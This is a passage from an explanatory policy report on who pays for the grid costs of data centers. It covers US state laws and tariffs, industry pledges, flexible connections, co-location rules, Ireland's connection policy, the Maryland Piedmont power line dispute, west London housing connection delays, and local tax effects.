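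The law leaves prices to the commission, so its effect depends on later rate cases. It also applies only to investor-owned utilities, so it doesn't cover some of Oregon's largest data centers, which are in the east of the state and supplied by a customer-owned cooperative that sets its own prices.

The Connecticut General Assembly (2025) lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon as states whose laws require special tariffs for large customers. Other laws leave regulators more freedom. *Data Centers Electricity Payments* (McWard, 2026) describes two laws from 2025: Utah's makes large customers pay the reasonable extra costs of serving them, and Virginia's required the commission to review whether its customer classes were still reasonable. Texas's Senate Bill 6, also from 2025, covers transmission costs, how large customers connect, and when they must cut their use.

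A 2026 Vermont bill would put data centers in a separate class, and one in Washington State from the same year would require investor-owned utilities to submit a special tariff or contract for very large users. Wisconsin legislators were considering a bill introduced in 2025. All three were still proposals when McWard compiled the list in February 2026.

A law has two main advantages over a tariff that a utility proposes. It can apply to all the utilities a commission regulates, including those that would rather offer discounts to attract data centers, and a later commission can't simply abandon it. But legislators can't easily know the right price for each utility, and a percentage written into law is hard to change if it's wrong.

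The US House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved a bipartisan bill that would make data centers pay grid costs, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The full House and the Senate would also have to pass it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill in February that would require large data centers to get their power from sources separate from the grid. Neither bill appears to have become law.

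States control retail electricity prices, and any federal law has to account for that. Under a 1978 law, Congress can require state commissions to consider a pricing standard, but they can reject it. A bill that followed this model would be easier to pass but wouldn't guarantee that any household paid less. Imposing a rule directly would protect customers in every state, but state regulators would probably object to it as they have to FERC's plans for large loads.

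### What the technology companies have promised

Microsoft promised in January 2026 that its data centers would not raise other people's electricity prices. It said it would ask utilities and regulators to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its sites, including new network equipment. The promise depends on regulators, because Microsoft can't set its own price. Microsoft has criticized data center agreements in Wisconsin for failing to protect ratepayers, which suggests that it has taken the promise seriously in at least one case.

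Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, made a more specific commitment in February. It promised to pay, through higher monthly charges, the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, and to bring new power plants online to match their demand. Where those plants aren't ready, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and would cover the increase.

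That last promise addresses a cost that large-load tariffs generally miss, but that cost is hard to estimate. In the earlier auction example, four data centers of 500 MW each could together add $9.1 billion to other customers' yearly capacity costs. With only three of them, the region would still have needed some of the expensive plants and the price would have been the same, so each owner could honestly calculate that its own effect was zero. The promise is useful only if the experts agree to divide the combined effect among the data centers that cause it.

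On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to build, buy or fund enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The companies will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity, according to TechInformed.

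Read literally, the pledge goes beyond an 85 percent minimum. In the 500 MW example, a company that paid for everything it reserved would owe $60 million a year instead of $51 million. But the pledge is voluntary. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as industry self-commitment in place of new legal mandates. A household whose bill rises can't use the pledge to get money back. Its terms become enforceable only when a utility writes them into a contract or a regulator puts them into a tariff.

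In July President Trump announced many more signers, including 23 governors and 187 utilities and data center developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’*. The EPA (2026) said the pledge would now cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure doesn't show how many data centers are paying more because of the pledge. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reported that most Republican governors were signing, while Democrats said the White House hadn't contacted them.

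Utilities' support could help in practice because they write the tariffs that regulators approve. But they recover their costs no matter which customers pay, so they have less reason than a household to insist that a data center pay the full amount.

It is too soon for the pledge to have had much effect on bills. Most of the data centers that companies have planned since March aren't yet drawing power, and contracts signed before then may not reflect the pledge. The White House nonetheless says the pledge is already bringing consumers relief and gives Georgia as an example, MeriTalk reports.

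The developer SB Energy is to pay $4.2 billion for transmission to serve a planned data center campus in Piketon, Ohio, so that existing customers' rates don't rise, according to Edison Electric Institute's *Large Load Projects and Tariffs*. The campus is part of a trade deal between the United States and Japan, so the payment isn't clear evidence that the pledge changed what the company was willing to pay. The chair of Ohio's utility commission cited the pledge when announcing the August rules on default supply, which do bind data centers.

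Secrecy makes all these promises hard to check. Martin and Peskoe found that regulators often keep the terms of special contracts confidential. The pledge could lead to more such contracts because it encourages companies to negotiate separate rates. The Smart Electric Power Alliance argues that published tariffs are more transparent and consistent. Even with a published tariff, outsiders may not know how much capacity a data center has reserved or what the utility spent to serve it.

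If a commission published how much capacity a data center had reserved and how much the utility had spent to serve it, anyone could use the published price and minimum to work out what other customers might have to pay. In the example, with 500 MW reserved and $1 billion spent, they might have to pay $49 million in the first year.

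## Flexible connections and on-site power

A large-load tariff determines who pays for a new line. With a flexible connection, a data center's owner agrees to take less power from the grid when asked, which can make the line unnecessary or let the data center open years before the line is ready.

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and existing customers use 900 MW at their busiest hour. If a data center asks for 300 MW, engineers would normally add the two and conclude that the line needs an upgrade to carry 1,200 MW. But if the other customers use more than 700 MW in only 60 hours a year, the line can meet the data center's full demand the rest of the time. During those 60 hours, the data center has to cut its use by whatever the others use above 700 MW. If the cut averages 80 MW, it loses 4,800 MWh a year, less than 0.2 percent of its electricity. At the worst hour, it has to cut 200 MW,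 two-thirds of its demand.

Networks keep spare capacity in case a line fails, so some data centers may need to cut demand only after such a failure, and then within minutes. In a given year, this may not happen at all. The arrangement can also be temporary. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, note that a customer who pays for an ordinary connection would face interruptions only until the network company finishes the upgrades.

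### How a data center cuts its demand

Training an AI model can take weeks, so an operator can pause it for an afternoon. Users expect a model to answer immediately, but the operator can sometimes send that work to another region. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that answering users takes 60 percent of the energy a model consumes in a year, and training 30 percent. Operators can also run the chips more slowly.

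In the best-known trial, held in Phoenix in 2025, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours while keeping the computing service within agreed limits. The study *Shift or curtail?* (August 2026) says very large data centers might be able to cut their power use by about a quarter for several hours. But the 256 chips in Phoenix draw less than 1 MW, and measured results from whole sites are still scarce.

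Google has reduced non-urgent computing when grids were under stress, including in Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan. A cryptocurrency miner in Texas has at times cut its demand by 95 percent, and in one month it earned more from such cuts than from mining bitcoin. Miners can stop easily because no customer is waiting for the result. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance to seek faster connections for flexible data centers and standard ways to measure whether they are as flexible as promised.

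A battery lets the computers keep running while the site draws less from the grid. To replace 500 MW for eight hours, the owner needs 4,000 MWh of storage. At $250,000 per MWh, that costs $1 billion, as much as the transmission project in the earlier examples. Most data centers already own backup generators, which can run as long as they have fuel, but air pollution rules limit their use.

### How much demand could connect

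Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the American power system could serve with such cuts. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together account for 95 percent of the country's peak. For each area, they treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much it would have to give up:

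cut in each hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit, or zero if the total is below the limit

They increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it would otherwise use.

| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load the country could add | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

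The cuts in the first row total the equivalent of 22 hours of complete shutdown. Spread over 85 hours, they average about a quarter of the new load, which is what the Phoenix trial achieved. But in about 12 of those hours, the required cut is more than half of the new load.

The estimate leaves out the network. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that a data center can overload the nearest substation even when it keeps regional demand below its peak. They also ignore limits on how quickly power plants can start and change their output. They think they may have underestimated the room available, because grid operators keep reserves above the highest demand on record, but operators need much of that reserve to cover breakdowns.

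Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (November 2026) tested the idea in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, using a model that simulates the hourly operation of 2024's power plants and batteries in 16 regions. In the model, the country could add 50 GW of new load while cutting less than 0.1 percent of that load's energy. No region would need cuts in more than 20 hours a year, and no cut would last longer than eight hours.

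In 14 of the 16 regions, the new load would have to cut its power use by more than 90 percent in at least one hour. An owner who can slow the computers by a quarter would therefore need batteries or generators for most of the rest, or have to shut the site down. With 100 GW of new load, the amount the new alliance says flexibility could accommodate, the average data center would face cuts in 146 hours a year. The longest cut, in one region, would last 43 hours.

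These results also assume that developers build where the grid has the most spare capacity. Johnson and colleagues repeated the calculation for 49 GW of data centers expected by 2030, using the locations companies have announced. The region that includes Virginia would get about 13 GW instead of less than 4 GW, and its data centers would have to cut their demand for more than 550 hours a year.

Johnson and colleagues call their figures upper bounds, partly because they too leave out lines within each region. But their assumption that no region had spare generating capacity in 2024 could make the figures too low, because PJM still had some. The assumption is more realistic for a data center that opens in 2028, since PJM expects a shortfall by then.

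Flexibility protects other customers from the cost of new equipment, but not necessarily from higher energy prices. If the country served 75 GW of new load without building any power plants, older and less efficient plants would run more, and the wholesale energy price would be 4 percent higher than with new plants. At 150 GW, it would be 28 percent higher.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law on large loads, made some cuts in electricity use compulsory. Most of its rules apply above a threshold of 75 MW, which the state's utility commission can lower. Owners of sites above the threshold must tell the utility whether they have a similar connection request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. They must also disclose backup generators that can supply at least half the site's demand.

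The law gives the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), three ways to use large loads when power is short:

- After it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy in the market, ERCOT can have the utility order sites with such generators to start them or cut their demand. The law doesn't override pollution limits.
- Utilities must be able to cut off large customers that connect directly to transmission after 2025 when they have to impose blackouts. Critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.
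- ERCOT must create a service that pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers who already cut their use when wholesale prices rise can't take part, so other Texans won't pay for a reduction they would have got anyway.

These powers can spare households a blackout, but the data center still needs a power line. ERCOT's connection process, approved in June 2026, comes closer to a true flexible connection. According to the American Public Power Association, it includes an option for customers who let ERCOT cut their power use when local lines are full.

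That route has had little chance to produce results. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, which had reached an estimated 474 GW, and ERCOT delayed its review of the first group of projects (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Later that month, Walton reported that ERCOT aimed to complete the audit by December.

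The commission adopted its connection standards on September 18, during the pause. It dropped a nonrefundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). The fee would have been $50,000 per MW, or $25 million for a 500 MW site (Novaknown, *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid*, 2026). Developers will instead pay $100,000 for the first study, the lowest amount the law allows. A utility doesn't have to report unused capacity to ERCOT until the customer is 24 months behind schedule, so a stalled project can hold capacity that another data center could use.

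### Ireland's policy for large energy users

Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities told network operators to offer a data center a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the power system. The law firm William Fry describes the effect as a de facto moratorium in *CRU publishes long-awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

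The commission replaced that direction on December 12, 2025. Its new policy covers only data centers, and the strictest requirements apply above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three criteria: a data center's ability to provide generation on site or nearby, new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of its annual demand, and its location. The on-site or nearby generation must be dispatchable, meaning it can be turned on when needed. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that batteries also count and that the capacity must match the data center's demand.

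A 100 MW data center would need 100 MW of power plants or batteries. If it ran at 80 percent of its capacity, it would use about 701,000 MWh a year and need about 561,000 MWh from new renewable projects. Wind farms that average 30 percent of their maximum output would need about 213 MW of capacity to supply that.

The Irish regulator's February 2025 draft proposed replacing the mandatory demand cuts Ireland previously relied on with the generation requirement, according to Matheson's *Proposed Decision on Data Centre Connections* (2025). A data center can therefore keep computing when supplies are tight, while its plant sells power to the market. The developer pays for the plant, and other customers are better protected from price increases like the one PJM's shared capacity auction produced.

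The policy protects less reliably against long shortages. A battery that can deliver 100 MW for four hours can meet the data center's full demand for that time, but it is little help in a January week with little wind. Gas plants can cover that week, but they increase emissions. The 80 percent requirement doesn't prevent this, because it counts renewable output over a whole year. Matching generation also doesn't create room on a full local line, so the location criterion matters.

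### Data centers beside power plants

A data center next to a power plant can take electricity directly from it and draw little from the grid. If the network company charges only for what the site draws at peak hours, the owner may pay nothing for transmission in a year when the plant runs well. But the lines must still be large enough to supply the whole site if the plant breaks down, and other customers then pay for that backup capacity.

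By late 2024, data centers with nearly 8.5 GW of demand had asked PJM to study co-locating them with power plants, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. FERC found PJM's rules inadequate on December 18, 2025, and ordered it to offer several kinds of transmission service. Mondaq's *FERC Issues Order Providing Guidance for Co-Locating Power Plants with Data Centers* describes these services.

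Suppose a 500 MW data center sits beside a plant of the same size and transmission costs $100,000 per MW a year. The owner could choose:

| Service | What the site can take from the grid | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Full service, based on total demand | All 500 MW at any time | $50 million |
| Firm contract for 100 MW | Up to 100 MW at any time | $10 million |
| Non-firm contract | An agreed amount, but only when the grid has room | Depends on the rate FERC approves |

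Another non-firm service is temporary, for sites waiting for upgrades. The firm contract saves the owner $40 million a year. If the site never draws more than 100 MW, the contract doesn't shift the cost of backup to other customers, because planners don't need to build for the other 400 MW. But if the plant fails on the hottest afternoon of the year, the data center has to shed 400 MW or start its own generators at once. Without equipment to enforce the 100 MW limit, the contract would leave other customers bearing the risk.

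The law firm Foley & Lardner expects the order to curb the avoidance of transmission costs (*FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*). In June 2026, FERC accepted certain rates and terms for the three new services but rejected part of PJM's filing and required more changes (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026).

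None of these services replaces the power that other customers lose when a data center moves in beside an existing plant. Senate Bill 6 addresses that problem in Texas. ERCOT has 120 days to study a new arrangement with an existing plant, and the state commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. Any dispatchable capacity the plant previously offered the grid must remain available ahead of an expected emergency. The commission can also require that other customers be protected from the cost of lines the arrangement leaves underused.

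The commission adopted detailed rules for these arrangements in April 2026. In July it approved a data center beside a wind farm on the condition that the site cut its demand quickly in emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

The owner of a data center with no grid connection pays no network charges but has to build spare capacity, because the site has no outside backup. A 500 MW site powered by 100 MW turbines needs seven of them to keep running if one breaks down while another is under repair. Some owners instead use on-site plants until the grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup.

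### Getting more power through existing lines

A network company can sometimes free up capacity without asking customers to use less power. One cheap way is to adjust line ratings with the weather, using sensors that show when a line can safely carry more. PPL Electric Utilities, in Pennsylvania, put sensors on congested lines for around $1 million instead of rebuilding them for an estimated $50 million. At the rate in the earlier examples, the rebuild would have added about $5 million to the first year's revenue requirement, and the sensors about $100,000.

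Reconductoring replaces a power line's wires but keeps most of its towers. Ordinary wires have a steel core that expands as it heats, so the line sags. Newer ones have a composite core that expands much less and leaves room for more aluminum, so they can carry more current. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the nonprofit GridLab estimated in 2024 that such wires could roughly double a line's capacity for less than half the cost of a new line.

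| Option | Typical gain in capacity | Typical time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that follow the weather | 10% to 30% on average | Months to a year | A small fraction of a rebuild |
| New conductors on existing towers | Up to about 100% | 1.5 to 3 years | Less than half that of a new line |
| New line | As much as the company builds | 4 to 6 years, or over 10 for large plans | Highest |

Weather-based ratings and better wires are cheaper options, but neither works everywhere. Weather-based ratings add little capacity on hot, still afternoons, which is often when demand peaks. A flexible data center can work around this by using the extra capacity on cool or windy days and cutting its demand on the few days without it. Better wires help most on shorter lines, because voltage problems often limit long ones before heat does. With either option, a transformer at the end of the line may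 limit how much power can flow.

### Why owners hesitate

Owners who refuse interruptions rarely do so because of the lost computing alone. If interruptions cut a data center's output by 0.25 percent and it earns $3 billion a year, they cost it about $7.5 million. In the earlier example, waiting two years for a line cost the owner of a $10 billion site $1.5 billion.

Norris and colleagues give other reasons. Data center operators promise their customers nearly uninterrupted service and can owe penalties if they fail to provide it. When several companies rent space in one building, the operator must get them to agree on who cuts power use and who receives the payment. Programs that pay customers to reduce demand have also usually paid too little to be worth the trouble.

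A data center owner can plan for a cut of 100 MW for three hours, but not easily for an unlimited right to switch the site off. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts specify how deep, frequent and long the cuts can be, not only their share of annual energy. A limit of 0.25 percent of annual energy could mean 22 hours without any grid power or 175 hours at seven-eighths of full power, which require very different equipment.

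Backup generators would make deep cuts easier, but most burn diesel and pollute the air nearby. Federal rules have long limited emergency engines to about 100 hours a year of testing and other non-emergency use, with tighter limits on running them to support the grid. The 85 hours of cuts in the Duke study's mildest case could use up most of that allowance or exceed it. Cleaner engines can get permits for longer use, but they cost more.

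Gas turbines are also scarce. A data center owner who orders them to avoid waiting for the grid competes with utilities that need them for new power plants, and the largest models may not arrive until around 2030 or later. With a delay that long, the data center might open no sooner than if its owner had waited for a new power line.

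## What falls on the communities near data centers and power lines

Supplying power to a data center can harm people in ways that don't appear on an electricity bill. A family can lose the use of part of its farm to a power line, or a housing developer can wait years for a connection. People who live near a data center may benefit from the taxes it pays to their local government, but people in another state who live along a line that serves it don't get those taxes.

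### How a cost becomes local

A company that builds a transmission line needs rights over every property on the route. It usually asks each owner to sell an easement, which lets the company build and maintain the line while the owner keeps the land. If an owner refuses, the company may be able to use eminent domain, a power in US law that lets governments and legally authorized companies take private property for public use in return for compensation.

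StopPATH WV, a blog run by opponents of power lines, says companies offer a single payment at market value for the strip of land under the line, and the owner keeps paying property tax on it. Farmers can often still grow crops under the wires, but they can't build a barn there and have to steer machinery around the towers. If the case goes to court, the owner can usually also claim for any loss in value of the rest of the property. A neighbor who can see the towers but owns none of the strip usually gets nothing.

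Network charges can also be higher for households served by a small local utility. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation for a data center that never opens, and the substation adds about $10 million to the utility's revenue requirement in the first year. If the utility delivers 20 million MWh a year, a household that uses 10 MWh pays $5 more that year. If a small-town utility delivers only 1 million MWh, the same household pays $100 more.

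A data center can reserve a local substation's spare capacity years before it needs the full amount. New homes and businesses then have to wait for an upgrade, as they do in much of the Netherlands.

### The Maryland Piedmont line

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a proposed 67-mile, 500-kilovolt line through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. PJM chose it in December 2023 as part of the $5 billion package of projects that Maryland's consumer advocate later protested. The developer, PSEG Renewable Transmission, is part of a New Jersey utility group. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, the line needs a 150-foot-wide strip across more than 400 properties, including farmland, old forest and protected land. The strip would cover about 1,200 acres, an average of about three acres per property.

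"They want to use Maryland as an extension cord," landowner Betsy McFarland said in Scotten's *As AI drives up electricity demand, rural residents get caught* (2025). She is mostly right about where the demand is. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, infers in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project* that about 800 MW of the 7,500 MW of data center growth behind the package is at a site in Frederick County, one of the counties the line would cross. It puts most of the rest in northern Virginia.

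PJM says the line is needed because of power plant closures as well as data centers. According to its fact sheet, *Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project*, more than 11,000 MW of power plants have closed or will close, including Brandon Shores and Wagner near Baltimore. Without new lines, PJM expects overloads that could cause blackouts in Maryland. It also expects the line to relieve a long-standing bottleneck between Pennsylvania and Maryland, which would generally lower prices, although it hasn't studied that benefit. PJM says no developer proposed a project on existing rights of way that could do the same job.

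These are good reasons to think Maryland needs more transmission capacity, but weaker evidence that it needs this particular line. According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, PJM doesn't consider batteries, new power plants or cuts in demand as alternatives unless they are already approved and in development. The agency had about a month to review the whole package. In August 2024 it had no position on the Piedmont line and complained that PJM hadn't published the data needed to compare alternatives.

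PJM estimated that the line would cost $390 million, while PSEG's inflation-adjusted estimate was $424 million. PJM's rules spread regional costs widely. In its complaint to FERC, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel calculated that Maryland customers would pay $628 million of the package's $5.1 billion, or about 12 percent. If the same percentage applied to the Piedmont line, they would pay about $52 million and customers elsewhere would pay the other $372 million, although all the land would come from three Maryland counties.

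### Surveys on private land

PSEG can't take land by eminent domain until the Maryland Public Service Commission grants the line a certificate. Before the commission decides, state environmental reviewers want field studies of the route. Many landowners refused to let surveyors onto their property, so PSEG submitted studies based on existing data, which the reviewers said they couldn't verify.

In June 2025 PSEG sued 117 landowners for survey access, according to The Daily Record's *Piedmont power line sparks preliminary eminent domain questions* (2026). The owners argued that Maryland law gives survey access only to a body with the power of eminent domain, which PSEG won't have without a certificate. A federal judge ruled for PSEG, and an appeals court upheld the order in August 2026. The trial judge reasoned that the process would be unworkable if PSEG needed a certificate to do the studies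 and the studies to get a certificate, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *PSEG Renewable Transmission LLC v. Arentz Family, LP*.

The owners' reading fits the wording of the statute well, but it would let them block studies the state needs to judge the damage the line would do. Those studies could support the owners' case against the line.

The trial judge described the surveys as temporary, limited and non-invasive, and owners can claim damages if surveyors harm their land. Joanne Frederick, who leads a group opposing the line, bought back her great-grandparents' 100-acre farm in 2020. She said in Focal News' *Maryland Landowners Ask Supreme Court to Block Power Line Surveys* (2026) that surveyors have come six or seven times and that "it feels like a violation". When PSEG later sued for access to public property rights as well, Carroll County (2026) objected because the survey law covers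 only private land.

In November the landowners asked the US Supreme Court to hear their case, as Willis (2026) reported in *Opponents of controversial Maryland power line ask Supreme Court*. The court accepts very few such petitions. Even if the landowners win, the ruling would cover only the surveys, and the state commission would still decide whether PSEG can build the line.

The Maryland Public Service Commission aims to make that decision around July 20, 2027, according to its *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026). It will first hold public hearings in each county, starting in March, and then trial-style hearings that end on May 21, 60 days before the target date. PSEG expects construction to take 15 to 18 months, according to WCBM's *PSEG plans to push back Maryland Piedmont power line completion until 2028*. The line would then be ready between October 2028 and January 2029.

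PSEG's contract with PJM called for service by June 2027, and PJM has warned of blackouts from that month. The landowners are only one reason for the delay. State reviewers estimate that they need about 30 months to assess an application, and PSEG applied in December 2024, so the review alone would have lasted until about June 2027. Brandon Shores and Wagner now have agreements that pay them to stay open until 2029, which reduces the immediate risk but adds to customers' bills.

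In interviews for *‘This is our livelihood.’* (Johnson, 2026), West Virginia residents in the path of a proposed 107-mile power line said they fear for their homes and farms.

### Homes waiting for power in west London

In 2022, housing developers in the London boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow learned that they might have to wait until sometime between 2027 and 2030 for electricity connections. The Greater London Authority, the city's government, blamed this largely on a "rapid influx of batteries and data centres", according to City AM's *Developers warned*. DatacenterDynamics reported delays of up to ten years for large housing developments, but said builders and data center companies denied there was a problem. By November 2022, 19 developments with about 5,300 homes were waiting for connections, according to UK Property Forums.

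Those 5,300 homes needed little power. *London data centres use 750,000 homes' worth of electricity* (Elton, 2026) puts the peak demand of London's 99 data centers at about 760 MW, or roughly 1 kW for each of the 750,000 homes. At that rate, the 5,300 homes would draw a little over 5 MW, about a twentieth of what a 100 MW data center uses. New homes with electric heating could need two or three times as much, but still far less than one large data center.

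The homes had to wait because the network companies gave out capacity in the order that customers applied, and a housing developer may not apply until its plans are well advanced. If a data center takes the last 100 MW at a substation, a development that needs 1 MW has to wait for the same upgrade as another data center would.

As a first remedy, the network companies agreed in a 2022 letter published by the Greater London Authority that transmission limits wouldn't apply to customers who added less than 1 megavolt-ampere (MVA, roughly 1 MW) of demand a year. This suits housing because developers build large estates in stages. At 1 kilowatt per home, the allowance covers about 1,000 new homes a year on each site. The companies later raised the 1 MVA threshold for some projects, provided the local distribution network has room.

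The local network company, Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN), also looked for capacity that customers had reserved but weren't using. Some had canceled their projects, and others had overestimated how much power their buildings would need. These unused reservations accounted for part of the shortage. According to the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025), SSEN was able to offer capacity or an earlier date to all 34 developers on a list the authority had drawn up.

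SSEN had less success when it tried to pay customers and battery owners to ease the strain on the network at busy times. It sought 81 MW in May 2024 and another 160 MW that August, but got less both times. Companies that offer this service said they couldn't find enough suitable equipment in the area.

By February 2025, stalled sites with permission for 11,690 homes had a way to connect. The London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) says that more than 12,000 homes "were connected", but the GLA's word is "unlocked", meaning that the developer had secured a connection. Builders may not have finished the homes. Still, the worst of the delay seems to be over, because only one of the 74 developments the GLA had worked with was ready to proceed but lacked a way to get all the power it needed.

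The underlying shortage remains. The GLA expects work on the transmission network to last until 2037, and until then new housing will have to depend on SSEN's smaller fixes. SSEN says it is investing £300 million in west London, and it will recover that cost through its ordinary charges, which are paid by customers well beyond the three boroughs.

More data centers are also coming. After a local authority approved one near Heathrow Airport in August 2026, Ofgem warned that new data center projects could delay investment in the grid (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*). The London Assembly, which scrutinizes the mayor, wants the national government to make data centers a separate category in planning law so that planners can consider their power needs. In October its planning committee asked the mayor to give boroughs clearer guidance (*Clearer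 rules required for London’s data centre boom*, 2026). Both steps could help councils see when a data center is about to use up the power their housing plans depend on, but neither would add capacity.

### Which governments gain

A data center can bring substantial tax revenue to its local government. In Virginia, local governments tax both the buildings and the computers inside them. In its 2024 audit, JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with established data center industries. A county can use that money for schools or to lower homeowners' taxes.

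To attract data centers, Virginia exempts qualifying ones from sales tax on computers and other equipment. The exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to JLARC. Most of that tax would have gone to the state, with a share going to local governments. JLARC estimated that the state got back about 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it gave up. Virginia wouldn't collect the full $928 million by ending the exemption, because some companies would build elsewhere.

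| Government | What it gains | What it gives up, or its residents pay |
|---|---|---|
| County with the data center | Property tax on buildings and computers | Its share of any sales tax exemption; local network capacity |
| State with the data center | Income tax from construction and permanent jobs | Most of the exempted sales tax |
| County along the line | Property tax on the line, where the law allows it | Use of land, and possibly lower property values |
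| Neighboring state in the same grid region | Perhaps a more reliable grid | Part of the line's cost and higher capacity prices |

A county that hosts a data center can collect far more property tax than the counties a power line crosses. At a tax of 1 percent of cost, a $10 billion data center would bring its county $100 million in the first year, while the $424 million Piedmont line would bring its three counties about $4 million in total. The data center county's revenue would fall as the computers lost value, unless the owner kept replacing them.

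A host county may approve a data center that raises costs for the wider region, partly because its officials answer to local voters. Those voters benefit from the tax revenue, while most of the people who pay for the regional lines live elsewhere.

### Moratoria and canceled projects

Some communities oppose data centers despite the tax revenue. Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks these disputes, reported in January 2026 that at least 25 American data center projects were canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as the year before. Opponents mentioned water most often, followed by electricity use and prices. Most disputes involve several complaints, so the count doesn't show how many projects failed because of electricity costs.

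In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centers of 20 MW or more that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said a pause was appropriate given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, but objected that the bill made no exception for a project in the town of Jay. In New York, a bill introduced in February would stop permits for at least three years while state agencies study the effects, including on electricity bills.

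A moratorium gives a government time to write a large-load tariff or plan its local network, and keeps substation capacity available for other customers. It protects households much less from regional costs, such as capacity prices and long-distance lines. If Frederick County had refused every data center, about 6,700 MW of the 7,500 MW of demand that prompted PJM's package would have remained.

### Payments, discounts and earlier planning

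Britain plans to pay people who live near new transmission lines. A 2025 law allows bill discounts for nearby households, and the government has proposed discounts of up to £250 a year for ten years for those within 500 meters. Separate guidance suggests that network companies give local communities £200,000 per kilometer of overhead line and £530,000 per substation, for projects such as sports facilities or energy-saving improvements.

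At the British rate, communities along the 108-kilometer Piedmont line would receive about £22 million (roughly $29 million), or about 7 percent of the line's cost. If PSEG recovered the money the same way as its other investment, it would add about $3 million to the first year's charges, spread over customers in 13 states.

The discount may fall well short of a household's loss. If a new line lowers the value of a £300,000 house by 5 percent, the owner loses £15,000 and gets £2,500 back over ten years. If the owner rents the house out, the tenant gets the discount and the owner bears the loss. The discount still helps neighbors who would otherwise get nothing.

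Higher payments to landowners would also be affordable. If land along the Piedmont route is worth $15,000 an acre, the whole strip is worth about $18 million, or 4 percent of the cost of the line. Paying owners twice the land's value would add less than $2 million to the first year's charges. More owners might then agree to sell, though probably not someone like Joanne Frederick, who bought her family's farm back to keep it.

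Data center companies sometimes agree to give the host community benefits such as money for schools or roads. They have little reason to offer the same to people along a distant power line, whose local governments have no say over the data center. If the cost of the line included payments to the communities along it, data centers would help fund those payments through their transmission charges.

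Residents complain that they hear about a line only after the main decisions have been made, a problem that earlier planning could address but money can't. PJM asked developers for proposals in February 2023 and chose the Piedmont line that December. PSEG held its first public sessions in July 2024, according to its *Community Engagement* page, and received more than 5,300 comments. Joanne Frederick learned of the line that July from a neighbor's text message. PSEG could still change the route then, but PJM had already chosen a new line and its approximate endpoints.

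PJM could instead publish the likely corridors before choosing a project and let counties and landowners propose alternatives, such as better wires on existing towers. For this line, six months of consultation would have been short compared with the delay of about a year and a half it now faces. Many landowners would probably have opposed the line anyway, and earlier notice would have given them more time to organize. But state reviewers could have started arranging field studies sooner, and PJM would have had to explain, before signing a contract, why the alternatives wouldn't work.
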